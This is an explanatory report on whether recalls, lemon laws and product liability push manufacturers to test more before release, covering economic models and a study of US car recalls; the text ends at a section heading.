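# Do recalls, lemon laws and liability make manufacturers test more before release?

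## What are after-sale remedies, and what would show that they change testing?

An after-sale remedy is anything a manufacturer must do or pay once a product it has sold proves defective. The main kinds are recalls, repairs and refunds for individual buyers, damages for injured people, forced withdrawal from sale and, for products that run on software, patches. Lawyers and economists have long hoped that these remedies would also prevent defects, because a manufacturer that expects to pay for defects should take more trouble to avoid them. In the theory as Viscusi describes it in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, damages equal to the harm make an unsafe product more expensive to sell, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer.

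Whether makers respond by testing more is a narrower question. Pre-release testing, such as crash tests, clinical trials and software tests, is the work a firm does to find defects and dangers before sale or launch. It is one part of safety investment, which is all spending before sale that lowers the chance or size of harm, including spending on better designs and stronger materials. The subject has recently spread beyond cars and drugs. Galasso and Luo (2019) say in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that artificial intelligence and robotics have revived the debate over whether liability rules hold back technology.

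A hypothetical firm plans to sell 50,000 electric scooters at $400 each. Its engineers load the steering hinge 10,000 times on a test rig without a failure. Testing to 20,000 loads would cost $200,000 and delay the launch by six weeks. The engineers put the chance of a hidden weakness at only one in ten, so the firm launches without the extra testing. In the second year, hinges begin to crack at around 15,000 loads, and some riders fall.

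Skipping the longer test would make financial sense if the firm expected only to have to fit a new $30 hinge to every scooter. That repair would cost $1.5 million, and at a one-in-ten chance the expected cost is $150,000, which is less than the price of the test. Adding $2 million in damages to riders raises the expected cost to $350,000, and the test starts to look cheap, though formal models refine this arithmetic a good deal. But the firm could also respond to the higher expected cost by fitting a thicker hinge without testing anything, buying insurance, or staying out of the scooter business.

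### The remedies, and who sets them off

A recall is a campaign, voluntary or ordered, to repair, replace or take back products already sold. *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for owners from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the procedure for cars. Makers start most recalls themselves, before NHTSA gets involved. Otherwise, NHTSA screens owners' complaints, opens an investigation if it suspects a trend, and may then order a recall. The maker can contest the order in a federal court, where NHTSA has to prove that the defect exists and affects safety. The maker need not repair anything until the court rules. In a recall, the maker chooses between repair, replacement and a refund less depreciation, and pays for it. The remedy is free to the owner if the car is up to 15 years old. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls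 of most other consumer goods, probably including the scooter.

Buyers can also get repairs and refunds individually, under a warranty or a statute. The dissatisfied buyer starts the process, and the maker pays, usually through its dealer. The best-known statutes are the American lemon laws, which entitle the buyer of a new car to a refund or replacement if repeated repairs fail, even if the defect is not dangerous. Individual refunds matter most for defects that do not justify a safety recall. NHTSA's examples include faulty air conditioners, poor paint and excessive oil consumption.

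A person injured by a product can sue for damages. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, estimate that Americans filed about 79,000 product liability cases in 2006, and they distinguish three grounds on which a claimant can win. A design defect is present in every unit, like the scooter's hinge. A manufacturing defect occurs when a particular unit departs from the design, for example because of a bad weld. A failure to warn means that the user wasn't told about a risk that a label could have disclosed. Testing a prototype can expose a weak hinge design, but only inspection on the production line will catch a bad weld.

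The maker pays the damages unless it has insured against them. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, reports that in the 1970s insurers rarely based premiums on how risky a firm's products were, so a careless maker might pay much the same as a careful one. But by one estimate he cites, the share of liability costs that firms carried themselves rose from 4.9 per cent in 1970 to 51.7 per cent in 1979. A recall does not release a maker from damages, so the scooter firm that pays for the new hinge still has to pay the rider with the broken wrist.

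Forced withdrawal stops further sales. A regulator starts it, sometimes through a court. For example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek an injunction or the seizure of dangerous goods. The maker loses its unsold stock and all the income it expected from the product. For a successful product, that loss can far exceed the cost of repairing the units already sold.

A patch is a change to software after sale. The maker normally decides on it and pays for it, and sending a finished patch to one more customer costs almost nothing. The scooter firm, for example, might cap the top speed remotely to reduce the load on the hinge. A patch can also legally count as a recall. US carmakers must file a safety recall for any unreasonable risk and fix it free of charge, whether the fault is mechanical, electrical or in software, according to a notice on the regulator's work in Safe Home Alabama's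 *Vehicle safety issue we want to hear from you*.

### Strict liability, negligence and approval before sale

A maker's risk from a lawsuit depends on the rule the court applies. Under strict liability, the maker pays for harm from a defect however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) gives an American example of each. Courts typically use strict liability for manufacturing defects, as when a customer found a mouse in a bottle of Coca-Cola. They mainly use negligence for design and warning defects, and the paper's example is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a moderate rear-end collision. Courts sometimes impose no liability, as when a man had signed a waiver before the flight in which he was hurt.

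Testing helps a firm in different ways under negligence and strict liability. A rider suing the scooter firm in negligence has to show that a reasonable firm would have built the hinge differently, and Geistfeld points out that the expense of proving this deters some injured people from suing. If a rider does sue, the firm can show the court a respectable test record even though its hinge broke. Under strict liability that record is no defence, so testing saves the firm money only if it leads to fewer injuries.

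Under pre-sale approval, a manufacturer may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted its test results. In the United States, new drugs must go through clinical trials and new aircraft designs need a type certificate, but carmakers certify for themselves that their models meet federal standards. Where a regulator prescribes the tests, an after-sale remedy can only increase testing beyond the required minimum. A study that finds no change in testing in such an industry may therefore be weak evidence about industries where no regulator prescribes tests.

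### What a study can measure

The most obvious measure is the amount of testing, in hours on the rig, kilometres on the track, or money. Firms seldom publish such figures, and company accounts do not reveal them. KPMG's *Research and development* (2025), a handbook on US accounting rules, reproduces the relevant standard, which counts testing a pre-production prototype as research and development but excludes routine testing during commercial production. The cost of crash-testing a prototype is therefore included in the same total as basic laboratory research, while the cost of end-of-line inspection is recorded elsewhere. If a carmaker's research and development spending rises after a lawsuit, the increase could reflect more testing or work on a new engine.

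Researchers have also asked manufacturers directly. Eads and Reuter's RAND report, *Designing Safer Products*, rests on interviews with product safety officials at major manufacturers, and other researchers have sent questionnaires to chief executives and risk managers. The answers are fairly direct evidence of how firms decide, but they come from people with an interest in making the firm look good or in complaining about lawyers. Geistfeld also warns that some of the surveys had poor response rates. Even an accurate count of testing hours would not show whether the tests could find a given defect. For example, the scooter firm could have repeated its 10,000-load test twenty times without seeing a crack.

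Development time, from the first design to the first sale, is easier to observe than testing. A maker that tests more will often launch later. But launches also slip because a supplier is late or demand is weak, and a firm that replaces track tests with computer simulations may test more in less time.

Design changes and patents show what a firm invented rather than how it searched for defects. Patents are public, dated and sorted by technology, so a researcher can count them for thousands of firms. But a patent on a stronger hinge may have followed from a test that broke the old one, or equally from an engineer's good idea, and a long test that finds nothing wrong produces no patent. Most patents also have little to do with safety, so the results depend a good deal on how the researcher picks out the relevant ones. A second measure helps because a firm could go on inventing while putting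 fewer products on the market. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, therefore follow both patents and new product launches at medical device firms.

Counts of defects in new products, such as the faults owners report in the first months, are useful because they roughly describe the product as it left the factory, before later repairs change its condition. But testing is only one way to lower these counts. Manufacturers can also use a better supplier or leave out a complicated feature.

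Injury rates are a poor guide to how much manufacturers test. A scooter maker's injury rate may fall because it repaired scooters it had already sold, or because riders read about the accidents and slowed down. The rate may rise even when every new scooter is better than the old ones, if more beginners start riding. Geistfeld adds that the usual figures do not separate accidents involving defective products from those involving sound ones, though liability is supposed to reduce only the first kind. If people grow richer and buy more ladders, more people will fall off sound ladders, and this can hide a real drop in accidents involving defective ones.

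Recalls and legal claims are even less direct evidence of testing before release, because it is uncertain whether more testing would raise or lower them. A recall requires a defect that somebody finds and acts on, so recalls can fall because there are fewer defects or because people look for them less. NHTSA notes that makers often discover safety defects through their own tests and inspections, and must then report them, so a carmaker that tests models already on sale more heavily may well announce more recalls for a while. Publicity has a similar effect, because many recalls begin with a complaint from the public, and owners who read about a cracked hinge will check their own.

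Counts of legal claims can also mislead. A law that makes suing easier will raise the number of suits even if the products don't change. Published court opinions are a worse measure because most cases settle before trial. Geistfeld observes that a very effective rule might lead every case to settle, so that none would appear in the law reports. Some studies instead use the change in a firm's share price after a lawsuit or recall. This helps in judging how large a threat investors see, but it doesn't show how the firm's engineers respond.

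### Separating the remedy from other causes

Even if a researcher obtained the scooter firm's test logs and found that testing hours had doubled after a change in liability law, the law might not have contributed to the increase.

Damage to reputation is the hardest cause of extra testing to separate from the remedies, because the two tend to occur together. Buyers avoid products they think are dangerous, even without a court case. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of Audi, whose US sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to fewer than 23,000 in 1988 after reports of sudden acceleration, although a government study later blamed the drivers. But buyers often learn of a danger only through a recall or lawsuit. If a defect doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 (Geistfeld's figures), an ordinary user could own the product for years and notice nothing. A firm that tests more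 after a recall may be reacting to the cost of repairs or to the bad publicity that came at the same time.

Regulators may also tighten a safety standard in the same years that courts become more generous to claimants, which makes it hard to tell which change manufacturers were responding to. Polinsky and Shavell rely on studies of accident trends and acknowledge that this objection applies to some of them. Technology also improves regardless of either change. According to Viscusi, US motor-vehicle deaths fell from 33.38 per 10,000 vehicles in 1913 to 1.51 in 2008, so almost any law passed in that period will appear to have preceded an improvement.

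The usual solution is a natural experiment, in which a change in law or events affects some firms and not others, so that a researcher can compare the two groups. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (Nobel Prize, 2021) retells the standard example, which comes from labour economics. In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger compared employment in fast-food restaurants on the two sides of the border. If they had only compared New Jersey before and after the increase, they could not have separated the effect of the wage from everything else that happened to the economy that year. They used Pennsylvania to estimate the effect of those other changes.

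Suppose one country adopts strict liability and its scooter makers go from 400 to 520 hours of testing per model. In a similar country without the new law, makers go from 400 to 480 hours because cheaper test rigs have come on the market. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two increases, 40 hours, rather than the full 120. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that testing hours would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the new law. Nobody can observe this directly, but similar changes in the years before the law make it more plausible. The method also needs a comparison group that the law doesn't affect, which is hard to find when makers sell the same product in many places. A maker that sells one scooter model in fifty states will not build a safer version for the state with the strictest courts. If it improves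 the model everywhere, a comparison between states will show little or no effect.

So researchers often compare types of product instead. Galasso and Luo study what happened after Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients who could no longer collect from Vitek sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer, and suppliers of materials for all kinds of implants feared being sued too. Galasso and Luo compare patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They leave out jaw and breast implants, because the scandals themselves might have put patients off, and they check that the two groups of patents followed similar trends before 1990. They also use foreign firms as a control, because these firms faced the same shifts in demand but had easier access to suppliers abroad. They then repeat the comparison using regulatory approvals of new devices.

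This design deals with most of the rival explanations, but patents still don't measure testing. Even a well-constructed comparison of injury rates would struggle to show whether a manufacturer had tested a product for longer or just fitted a thicker hinge. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 economics prize with Card, also showed that a natural experiment of this general kind can reveal the effect only on those whose behaviour it changed. An aircraft maker that already runs every test its regulator demands may not react to a new liability rule at all, and the response of an implant supplier worried about liability is weak evidence of what that aircraft maker, or a software firm, would do.

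## What does economic theory predict?

The scooter firm's arithmetic follows a general rule. A test's expected saving is the reduction in the chance of a defect multiplied by what the defect would cost the firm. The firm should keep spending on safety until, as Geistfeld puts it, one more dollar reduces the expected cost of injuries by only a dollar. After-sale remedies change what a defect costs the firm without changing the engineering, and economists disagree mainly about what belongs in that cost.

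### When a test pays for itself

Suppose a test costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a serious defect from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If a defect would bring $100 million in damages, the test saves the firm 6 per cent of that on average, or $6 million, so the firm runs it. If the firm could instead avoid all damages with a $20 million recall before anyone is hurt, the test would save only $1.2 million, and the firm would skip it. The firm gains from the test only if a defect would cost it more than $50 million.

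Society loses nothing when the manufacturer skips the test if the recall fully fixes the defect. With the test and no recall, the expected cost is $3 million for the test plus a 4 per cent chance of a $100 million loss, or $7 million in total. With the recall and no test, it is a 10 per cent chance of a $20 million recall, or $2 million.

But recalls usually start after some people have been hurt. If $40 million of harm occurs before the recall and nobody compensates the victims, a defect costs society $60 million and the test is worth $3.6 million, which is more than its price. The firm counts only its own $20 million, so it still skips the test. Less testing is therefore a loss only where the later remedy leaves harm uncompensated or unrepaired, and a study showing that recalls reduce testing would not by itself show that anyone was worse off.

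Victims can go uncompensated because they don't sue, nobody traces the injury to the product, or the firm lacks the money (the judgment-proof problem). Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, find that firms with limited liability check their products less before launch than is best for society.

A recall can also cost the firm far more than the repairs. In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic (2020) models a recall as a sign that the firm made little effort. The price of its products and the value of the firm fall, then recover steadily until the next recall. In the example, the test would be worth buying if the recall also reduced future profits by more than $30 million, bringing its total cost above $50 million.

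If buyers know the risks, damages may not be necessary to make a firm test. Buyers who expect to bear $100 million of harm from a defect will together pay $6 million more for the product that has passed the test. The firm then has the same reason to test whether it would lose money through damages or through a lower price. Geistfeld explains that this is why it makes no difference who is liable when buyers are fully informed.

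### The power to buy products back

Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, adds recalls to this analysis. In the model, a single manufacturer sells one unit to each of many initially identical buyers. After the sale, each buyer learns how much he values the product, and the manufacturer privately learns the expected harm from each unit. The manufacturer can then pay a fixed cost to contact the owners and offer to buy the product back.

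Under strict liability, owners expect full compensation for any injury, so they will keep using a dangerous product unless the firm offers them more for it than it is worth to them. The firm gains from each return as long as it offers less than the damages it would otherwise expect to pay. Because it is the only buyer, it can hold its offer down.

In an invented example, a product's expected harm is $300 a unit, and its value to owners is spread evenly between $100 and $500. The firm minimizes its costs by offering $200 to buy back each unit, and a quarter of owners accept. Another quarter value the product at between $200 and $300 and keep it, although the expected harm exceeds its value to them. Averaged over all units sold, the buyback saves the firm $25 and society $37.50, because owners who accept also gain. If contacting owners cost $30 a unit, the firm would not recall the product,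 though society would gain from a recall. Spier proves more generally that recalls under strict liability are too rare and the offers too low.

She compares this with a duty to warn after sale, a negligence rule under which the firm is not liable if it warns owners whenever the danger justifies the cost of a warning. Warned owners bear the cost of their own injuries, so they stop using the product if the expected harm exceeds its value to them. In the model, this produces the right amount of use. A court would need to know a great deal to apply the rule, including what the firm knew and how much owners valued the product.

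Spier then lets the firm spend money before sale to make a dangerous product less likely, and gives clinical trials and crash tests as examples. Write e for this spending, π(e) for the chance that the product is dangerous, h₀ for the average harm if it is, and B for the part of that harm that warnings or buybacks can be expected to save, after their costs. The firm spends up to the point where

−π′(e) × (h₀ − B) = 1.

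The left side is what one more dollar of safety spending saves, and it shrinks as B grows. B is zero when the firm has no liability, because the firm then never warns anyone or buys anything back. It is positive under strict liability and larger still under the duty to warn. Safety investment is therefore highest with no liability, lower under strict liability and lowest under the duty to warn. Welfare is highest under the duty to warn, lower under strict liability and lowest with no liability, for the same reason that the $2 million bill above was better than the $7 million one.

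The surprising result for firms without liability depends on buyers seeing how much the firm has spent on safety. Because buyers know that nobody will warn them later, they pay a large premium for a safer product now. Spier notes that the result still holds if only the firm knows what it spent but can prove it cheaply, because buyers will take silence as a bad sign. The result fails if the firm cannot prove what it spent. A duty to warn then gives the firm only a weak incentive to invest in safety, since it can escape liability by issuing a warning, and strict liability may do better. Spier does not fully model this case, but she suggests that compulsory product testing would be a useful supplement.

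For most products, this second situation seems more realistic, at least for testing. A customer can't tell whether the scooter's hinge survived 10,000 test loads or 20,000. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which reviews models of this kind, concludes that the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further care tends to fall below the efficient level and the more liability can improve it. Harm to bystanders has a similar effect, because bystanders have no say in the price.

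Firms can also invest too little in safety when buyers differ. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2020) models a market in which heavy users enjoy the product more but have more accidents. If heavy users still gain more overall, the firm is most at risk of losing light users, who have few accidents and will pay little for safety. The firm then disclaims liability in its contracts and underinvests in safety.

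### When liability also raises sales

Spier assumes that every potential buyer buys the product whatever the legal rule, so liability cannot change the number of units sold. In *Ex Ante Investment, Ex Post Remedies, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2012) allow liability to affect sales. In their model, a firm can invest before sale to make low quality less likely, and it can recall or otherwise remedy the product if it later learns that quality is low.

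More liability has two opposite effects on a firm's investment before sale. It reduces this investment by giving the firm a stronger reason to remedy defects later, which leaves less harm for early investment to prevent. Chen and Hua call this the substitution effect. Liability also increases early investment through the output effect. It makes buyers more willing to buy, and larger sales raise the return on a better design or a longer test because these improve every unit.

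The table applies both effects to the $3 million test, again with invented figures. It assumes that buyers know about the testing, so they will pay less if they expect to bear any of the loss from a defect. That loss includes harm and the cost of remedies.

| Liability | Units sold | Loss per unit if defective | Total loss | Value of the test | Does the firm test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: no recall | 40,000 | $1,000 | $40m | $2.4m | No |
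| Medium: a few repairs | 70,000 | $900 | $63m | $3.8m | Yes |
| High: prompt recall | 80,000 | $400 | $32m | $1.9m | No |

Between low and medium liability, sales grow quickly and the firm repairs little, so the output effect dominates and investment rises. Between medium and high liability, most cautious buyers have already entered the market, and the main change is that the firm recalls the product promptly, so investment falls. Chen and Hua show that investment can follow this inverted U, but different figures would give a steady rise or a steady fall.

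They also find that the firm always prefers full liability, because it works as a guarantee that buyers will pay for. Buyers may do better with less than full liability. For society as a whole, full liability tends to be best when a bad product could cause very large losses, but partial liability can be better when the possible losses are smaller.

An inverted U is hard to test. A stricter law might raise investment in an industry with little liability and lower it in an industry with heavy liability, and both results would fit the theory. Researchers can test the model only if they can also measure sales and recalls. If investment fell after a law became stricter, recalls should have become more frequent or more thorough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a related tension for firms that sell access to AI models. Making them liable raises safety investment directly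 but lowers it indirectly, and the balance depends on the kind of safety costs.

### Learning before and after launch

In Spier's model, the firm learns how dangerous its product is only after selling it, but real firms gather evidence both before and after launch. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models both stages. A new product is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. Tests before launch cost money, and their public results raise or lower the estimated chance that the product is good. After launch, ordinary use provides more evidence at no extra cost, possibly faster or slower than testing did.

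Somebody has to decide how low the estimate must fall before the firm abandons the project, how high it must rise before launch, and how low it must fall after launch before the product comes off the market. A planner acting for society might, for example, abandon the project at 30 per cent, launch at 80 per cent and withdraw at 50 per cent.

Without regulation, the firm in Henry and colleagues' model would not test at all. They assume that it earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, so it launches at once and never withdraws the product. Spier reaches the opposite result for a firm without liability because buyers in that model see how safe the product is and pay more for a safer one. Henry and colleagues implicitly assume that buyers do not. What a firm without liability will do therefore depends on which assumption better fits its customers.

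In the model, strict liability is a charge the firm pays for every period that a bad product stays on the market. If the firm collects the whole benefit of a good product, a charge equal to the whole harm makes it test, launch and withdraw exactly as the planner would. But if a good product also benefits people who do not pay the firm, as a vaccine does when it slows an epidemic, full liability would make the firm bear all the harm from a bad product while collecting only part of the benefit from a good one.

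A lower charge can correct the firm's decision about when to withdraw a product, but not how much it tests. Suppose the firm receives half of society's gains from a good product and pays half of society's losses from a bad one. It will withdraw at the right moment, because its gains and losses are reduced in the same proportion. But it pays the full cost of every test, and a test worth $4 million to society is worth only about $2 million to the firm. It therefore tests too little before giving up on doubtful products or launching promising ones. The best charge depends on how promising the product looks at the start. If it looks unlikely to succeed, the planner should set a lower charge to keep the research going. If it already looks good, a higher charge helps to prevent a hasty launch.

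An order to withdraw a product affects testing differently from liability, even if both would remove the product at the same moment. A liable firm chooses to leave the market when staying is no longer worth the expected damages, so it loses nothing by leaving. A firm under an order is still making money when it has to stop, so it wants more favourable evidence before it launches, to delay the point at which bad news might force it out. Henry and colleagues show that, if testing is cheap enough, the threat of forced withdrawal leads to a later launch than liability does. Liability also costs the firm money while the product is on sale, which makes it give up sooner on products that look doubtful.

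These results show that a firm can test less in two ways. It can launch with less evidence, which puts customers at risk, or abandon a weak project sooner, which injures nobody but may deprive society of a good product. A fall in total testing hours could reflect either.

The distinction matters most for approval before sale, where the firm decides only how long to keep testing. If others gain little from the product and the firm does not pay for harm, it may test a poor product for too long in the hope of lucky results. Henry and colleagues recommend liability in that case because it reduces testing. If others gain a great deal, Henry and colleagues recommend no liability and lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal.

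They think this explains why the balance between approval and liability differs across industries. Ordinary consumer goods, which they treat as having no such wider benefit, need little approval and face a good deal of liability. Drugs, whose wider benefits they consider large, face strict trials and, by their account, little liability. Aircraft come in between. They report that a drug takes an average of twelve years from pre-clinical testing to approval and a medical device three to seven years, while the Boeing 737 MAX had less than two years of tests. The pattern fits their explanation, but they ranked the benefits by judgement, for only a few industries, and nobody has measured them. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, so the example gives little support to short tests backed by liability.

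### Cheap, costly and incomplete recalls

In all three models, a cheap and effective remedy lowers the value of early testing. In 2000 the retailer Williams-Sonoma discovered that a small gas grill might leak propane. According to Spier, it traced nearly 1,000 buyers, partly through credit card records, and offered each a $200 refund and a $50 gift certificate. All but two of the grills were returned, and nobody had been injured. A firm that could count on such an outcome would have little reason to spend millions testing the valve. This is a case where B is large in Spier's model and the substitution effect is strong in Chen and Hua's. In Henry and colleagues' model, too, society should launch a product sooner when it can learn quickly from use and withdraw the product easily. Models of software patching use similar reasoning.

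The effect of a costly recall on testing depends on who decides whether to carry it out. If recalls are voluntary and owners are hard to reach, the firm will seldom carry one out. B then shrinks, and investment before sale rises towards its level without recalls, provided that the firm pays for injuries or buyers can see how safe the product is. If a regulator can order the recall, the cost works more like a fine. A compulsory recall costing $60 million would make the test in the example worth $3.6 million to the firm. Spier describes an earlier model by Anthony Marino in which the threat of an audit and an involuntary recall makes manufacturers design safer products. If reversing a launch is prohibitively expensive, the model of Henry and colleagues becomes the classic problem of an irreversible decision, where only learning before the decision can affect it.

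Incomplete recalls are more worrying. BernzOMatic recalled a gas heater in 1987, after carbon monoxide from it had killed almost forty people. The company offered $250 for each heater, which had originally cost $35, but Spier cites an estimate that more than 7,000 of the 40,000 sold stayed in use. She also cites an estimate that a third of recalled vehicles never get fixed.

When some owners don't respond to a recall, the firm can pay less while everyone else is worse off. In the earlier example, the recall costs $20 million if every owner responds. The defect causes $40 million of harm before the recall starts, and a full response would prevent another $60 million. If a third of owners don't respond, the repair bill falls to about $13 million, but the unrepaired units cause a further $20 million of harm. The pre-release test is then worth about $4.4 million to society, but $0.8 million to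 a firm that pays only for repairs.

Strict liability closes this gap if victims collect damages, because the firm still pays for injuries from unreturned units. The gap remains under a duty to warn, because a warning ends the firm's liability. The theory therefore predicts that firms will make the most harmful cuts in testing where recalls are cheap for them, many owners ignore the recalls and few victims are compensated. It also assumes that the firm will find out about the defect, but a firm that fears liability may prefer not to investigate.

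### What competition does to the incentive

In the textbook model, competition doesn't affect safety. Buyers compare products by price plus expected harm, so a monopolist and a firm with twenty rivals both choose the level of safety that minimizes this sum. But that model treats safety as a cost per unit, like a thicker hinge, whereas a test costs the same whether the firm sells a thousand units or a million. If four firms with separate designs share the market equally, a defect in one design causes $25 million of damages instead of $100 million. The $3 million test then saves each firm only $1.5 million, so none of them buys it. That may be efficient, since testing all four designs would cost $12 million and save $6 million, but a researcher would still see less testing in the more competitive industry.

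Competition also changes how much a good reputation is worth. In *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2017) study several firms that sell somewhat different products. Each firm invests in safety partly to protect its reputation. Buyers can also take care, but may take less if the firm must compensate them for all their losses. Partial liability combined with concern for reputation can therefore produce the right investment in safety.

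If rival products become more alike, prices fall and a good reputation brings in less profit. A scooter firm that makes $40 on each of 50,000 scooters a year has $2 million a year to lose if buyers leave. If close copies push its profit down to $10 a scooter, it has only $500,000 a year to lose. Liability then has to provide more of the incentive to test, and Chen and Hua find that the socially desirable level of liability rises.

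Adding firms has a less predictable effect. It also reduces the value of a reputation, but it can either raise or lower what a firm gains by reducing safety. An additional rival may therefore increase the need for liability in some markets and reduce it in others. The number of firms in an industry is a poor guide to how they will respond to a new liability law, and their profit margins may be a better one.

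## Do recalls lead carmakers to build more reliable cars?

American car recalls are large and frequent enough to test some of this theory. In 2016 they covered 50.5 million vehicles and cost carmakers almost $22.1 billion, according to Singh's *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect* (2021). Carmakers have had to pay for all the repairs since 1974, according to Bromiley and Marcus's *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (1989). They start most recalls themselves, but these recalls are not entirely voluntary. Singh models the decision as a game between the carmaker and the regulator, NHTSA, and finds that carmakers act early because they expect NHTSA to act if they don't.

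In the models above, a firm works out the cost of a recall in advance and tests accordingly, so an actual recall should not change its habits much. Most research on cars starts instead from the idea that firms grow complacent while nothing goes wrong, and that a big recall prompts them to look for faults.

### Reliability in the year after a recall

Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, tested this idea with data from 1995 to 2011 on 27 makes of car, such as Buick and Lexus. The makes belonged to 14 companies and accounted for about 95 per cent of US passenger-car sales. The data contain 459 observations, each covering one make in one year. In 75 of these, the make recalled nothing.

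The study measured the size of a make's recalls by dividing the number of vehicles it recalled in a year by its sales in the year before. It measured reliability with a survey by the research firm J.D. Power, which counts the problems owners report per 100 cars in the first 90 days, and reversed the score so that a higher number means fewer problems. The survey covers all the make's new models, including those not recalled, so repairs to recalled cars cannot by themselves improve the score.

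Kalaignanam and colleagues compared recalls in one year with reliability in the next, and with injuries and further recalls in the year after that. On average, the reliability score came about twelve months after the recall. They analysed changes from year to year, which removes any lasting difference between makes such as Porsche and Dodge. They also controlled for the company's cash reserves, its profitability and anything that affected all makes in the same year. The injury figures cover only accidents recorded as caused by vehicle faults.

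| Outcome | Coefficient on recall size | Change for a one-standard-deviation rise in recall size | Standard deviation of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, one year later (points) | 0.684 | +2.8 | 28 |
| Injuries, two years later (per million cars sold) | −0.879 | −3.6 | 184 |
| Number of recalls, two years later | −0.065 | −0.27 | 8.4 |

Larger recalls preceded better cars, fewer injuries and fewer recalls. All three results are statistically significant, but the effects are small. An increase of one standard deviation in recall size means recalling an extra 4.09 times the previous year's sales, or about 1.9 million cars for a make with average sales. That increase went with 2.8 fewer problems per 100 new cars, a tenth of a standard deviation.

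Even that figure is too high for an ordinary make, because the effect depends on the brand's reputation. Kalaignanam and colleagues took reputation from a survey in which the public rated each brand's quality from 0 to 10. Leaving out the controls and a term for shared parts, their equation is

change in reliability = 0.684 × change in recall size − 0.106 × change in (recall size × brand quality).

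The coefficient of 0.684 therefore applies to a brand that the public rates at zero. At the average rating of 5.11, the coefficient is 0.684 − 0.106 × 5.11, or about 0.14. Multiplying by 4.09 gives an improvement of only 0.58 points, the same figure Kalaignanam and colleagues report for an average brand. This means that a recall of 1.9 million cars is followed by about one fewer problem in every 170 new cars. The predicted improvement falls to zero at a rating of about 6.5.

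The average recall size was only 0.88, with a standard deviation of 4.09, so a few enormous recalls account for most of the variation. The results may therefore be informative about those few recalls but much less so about routine ones, such as a recall of 30,000 cars for a faulty latch.

Better new cars also explain little of the fall in injuries. When Kalaignanam and colleagues added reliability to the injury equation, the coefficient on recall size shrank only from −0.879 to −0.764, which suggests that reliability accounted for about an eighth of the association between larger recalls and fewer injuries. Repairs to cars already on the road may well explain much of the rest.

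Kalaignanam and colleagues scored each make on how much its models had in common, based on how few factories, platforms, engine sizes and models it had. Makes whose models had more in common gained about one point more in reliability from the same increase in recalls. This is probably because a firm that redesigns a bad bracket can put the new one in every model that uses it, which would make the cars more reliable without any extra testing.

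### Did the recalls cause the improvement?

Kalaignanam and colleagues describe their result as Granger causality, meaning that past recalls help predict reliability even after allowing for past reliability. A third factor could still drive both. For example, a new head of quality might recall cars to clear a backlog of old defects and also tighten inspection at the factory. Recalls would rise and new cars would improve a year later, but the recalls would not have caused the improvement.

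The usual protection against this is an instrument, a variable that affects the supposed cause but has no other connection with the outcome. The study uses advertising spending as an instrument for brand quality, and petrol prices as one for injuries, because people drive less when fuel is expensive. It also uses earlier values of reliability, injuries and recalls as instruments for the more recent ones. But it has no instrument for recall size, the variable that matters most. Singh similarly complains that most studies treat a recall as an external shock, even though firms decide whether to recall.

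Recall decisions respond to things other than the cars. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) found that news coverage affected voluntary recalls for severe defects but had no effect on forced recalls. Bad press could easily prompt both a recall and an effort to improve quality in the same month.

Competition is another rival explanation. American carmakers made far greater improvements in the 1980s than any found in the recall study. In *Recovering from a bad reputation*, Nichols and Fournier (1999) report that average defects per 100 vehicles fell from 740 in 1980 to 161 in 1989 at the three big Detroit firms, and from 205 to 119 for Japanese imports. By 1993 the figures were 119 for Detroit and 94 for the imports. They credit Japanese competition and the methods Detroit copied from Japanese carmakers. If weaker makes were still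 catching up after 1995, and also had more cars to recall, brands with poor reputations would appear to improve most after recalls. Kalaignanam and colleagues found this pattern, but they attribute it to complacency at the better brands.

Even without recalls, carmakers have a strong reason to reduce early faults, because they repair them under warranty. According to the Cato Institute's *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, General Motors' warranty costs exceeded $9 billion in 2004.

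Even if the recalls did cause the improvement, twelve months is too short for much of it to have come from testing new designs. Bromiley and Marcus report that Ford normally took 43 months to bring out a new car in the 1970s, and that it rushed the Pinto to market in 38. A car that an owner rates a year after a recall was mostly designed and tested before the recall. Within a year, a carmaker can inspect more cars at the end of the line, put pressure on a supplier or change a part in mid-production. The effects of longer prototype tests would appear several years later, after the period this study covers.

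The comparison also leaves out deterrence, because every make in the sample faced the same recall law throughout. If the law had made all of them double their testing in 1966, comparing makes with large and small recalls would not show it. The study measures how makes responded after a recall, and the prospect of a recall could matter much more or much less.

### Counting later recalls instead

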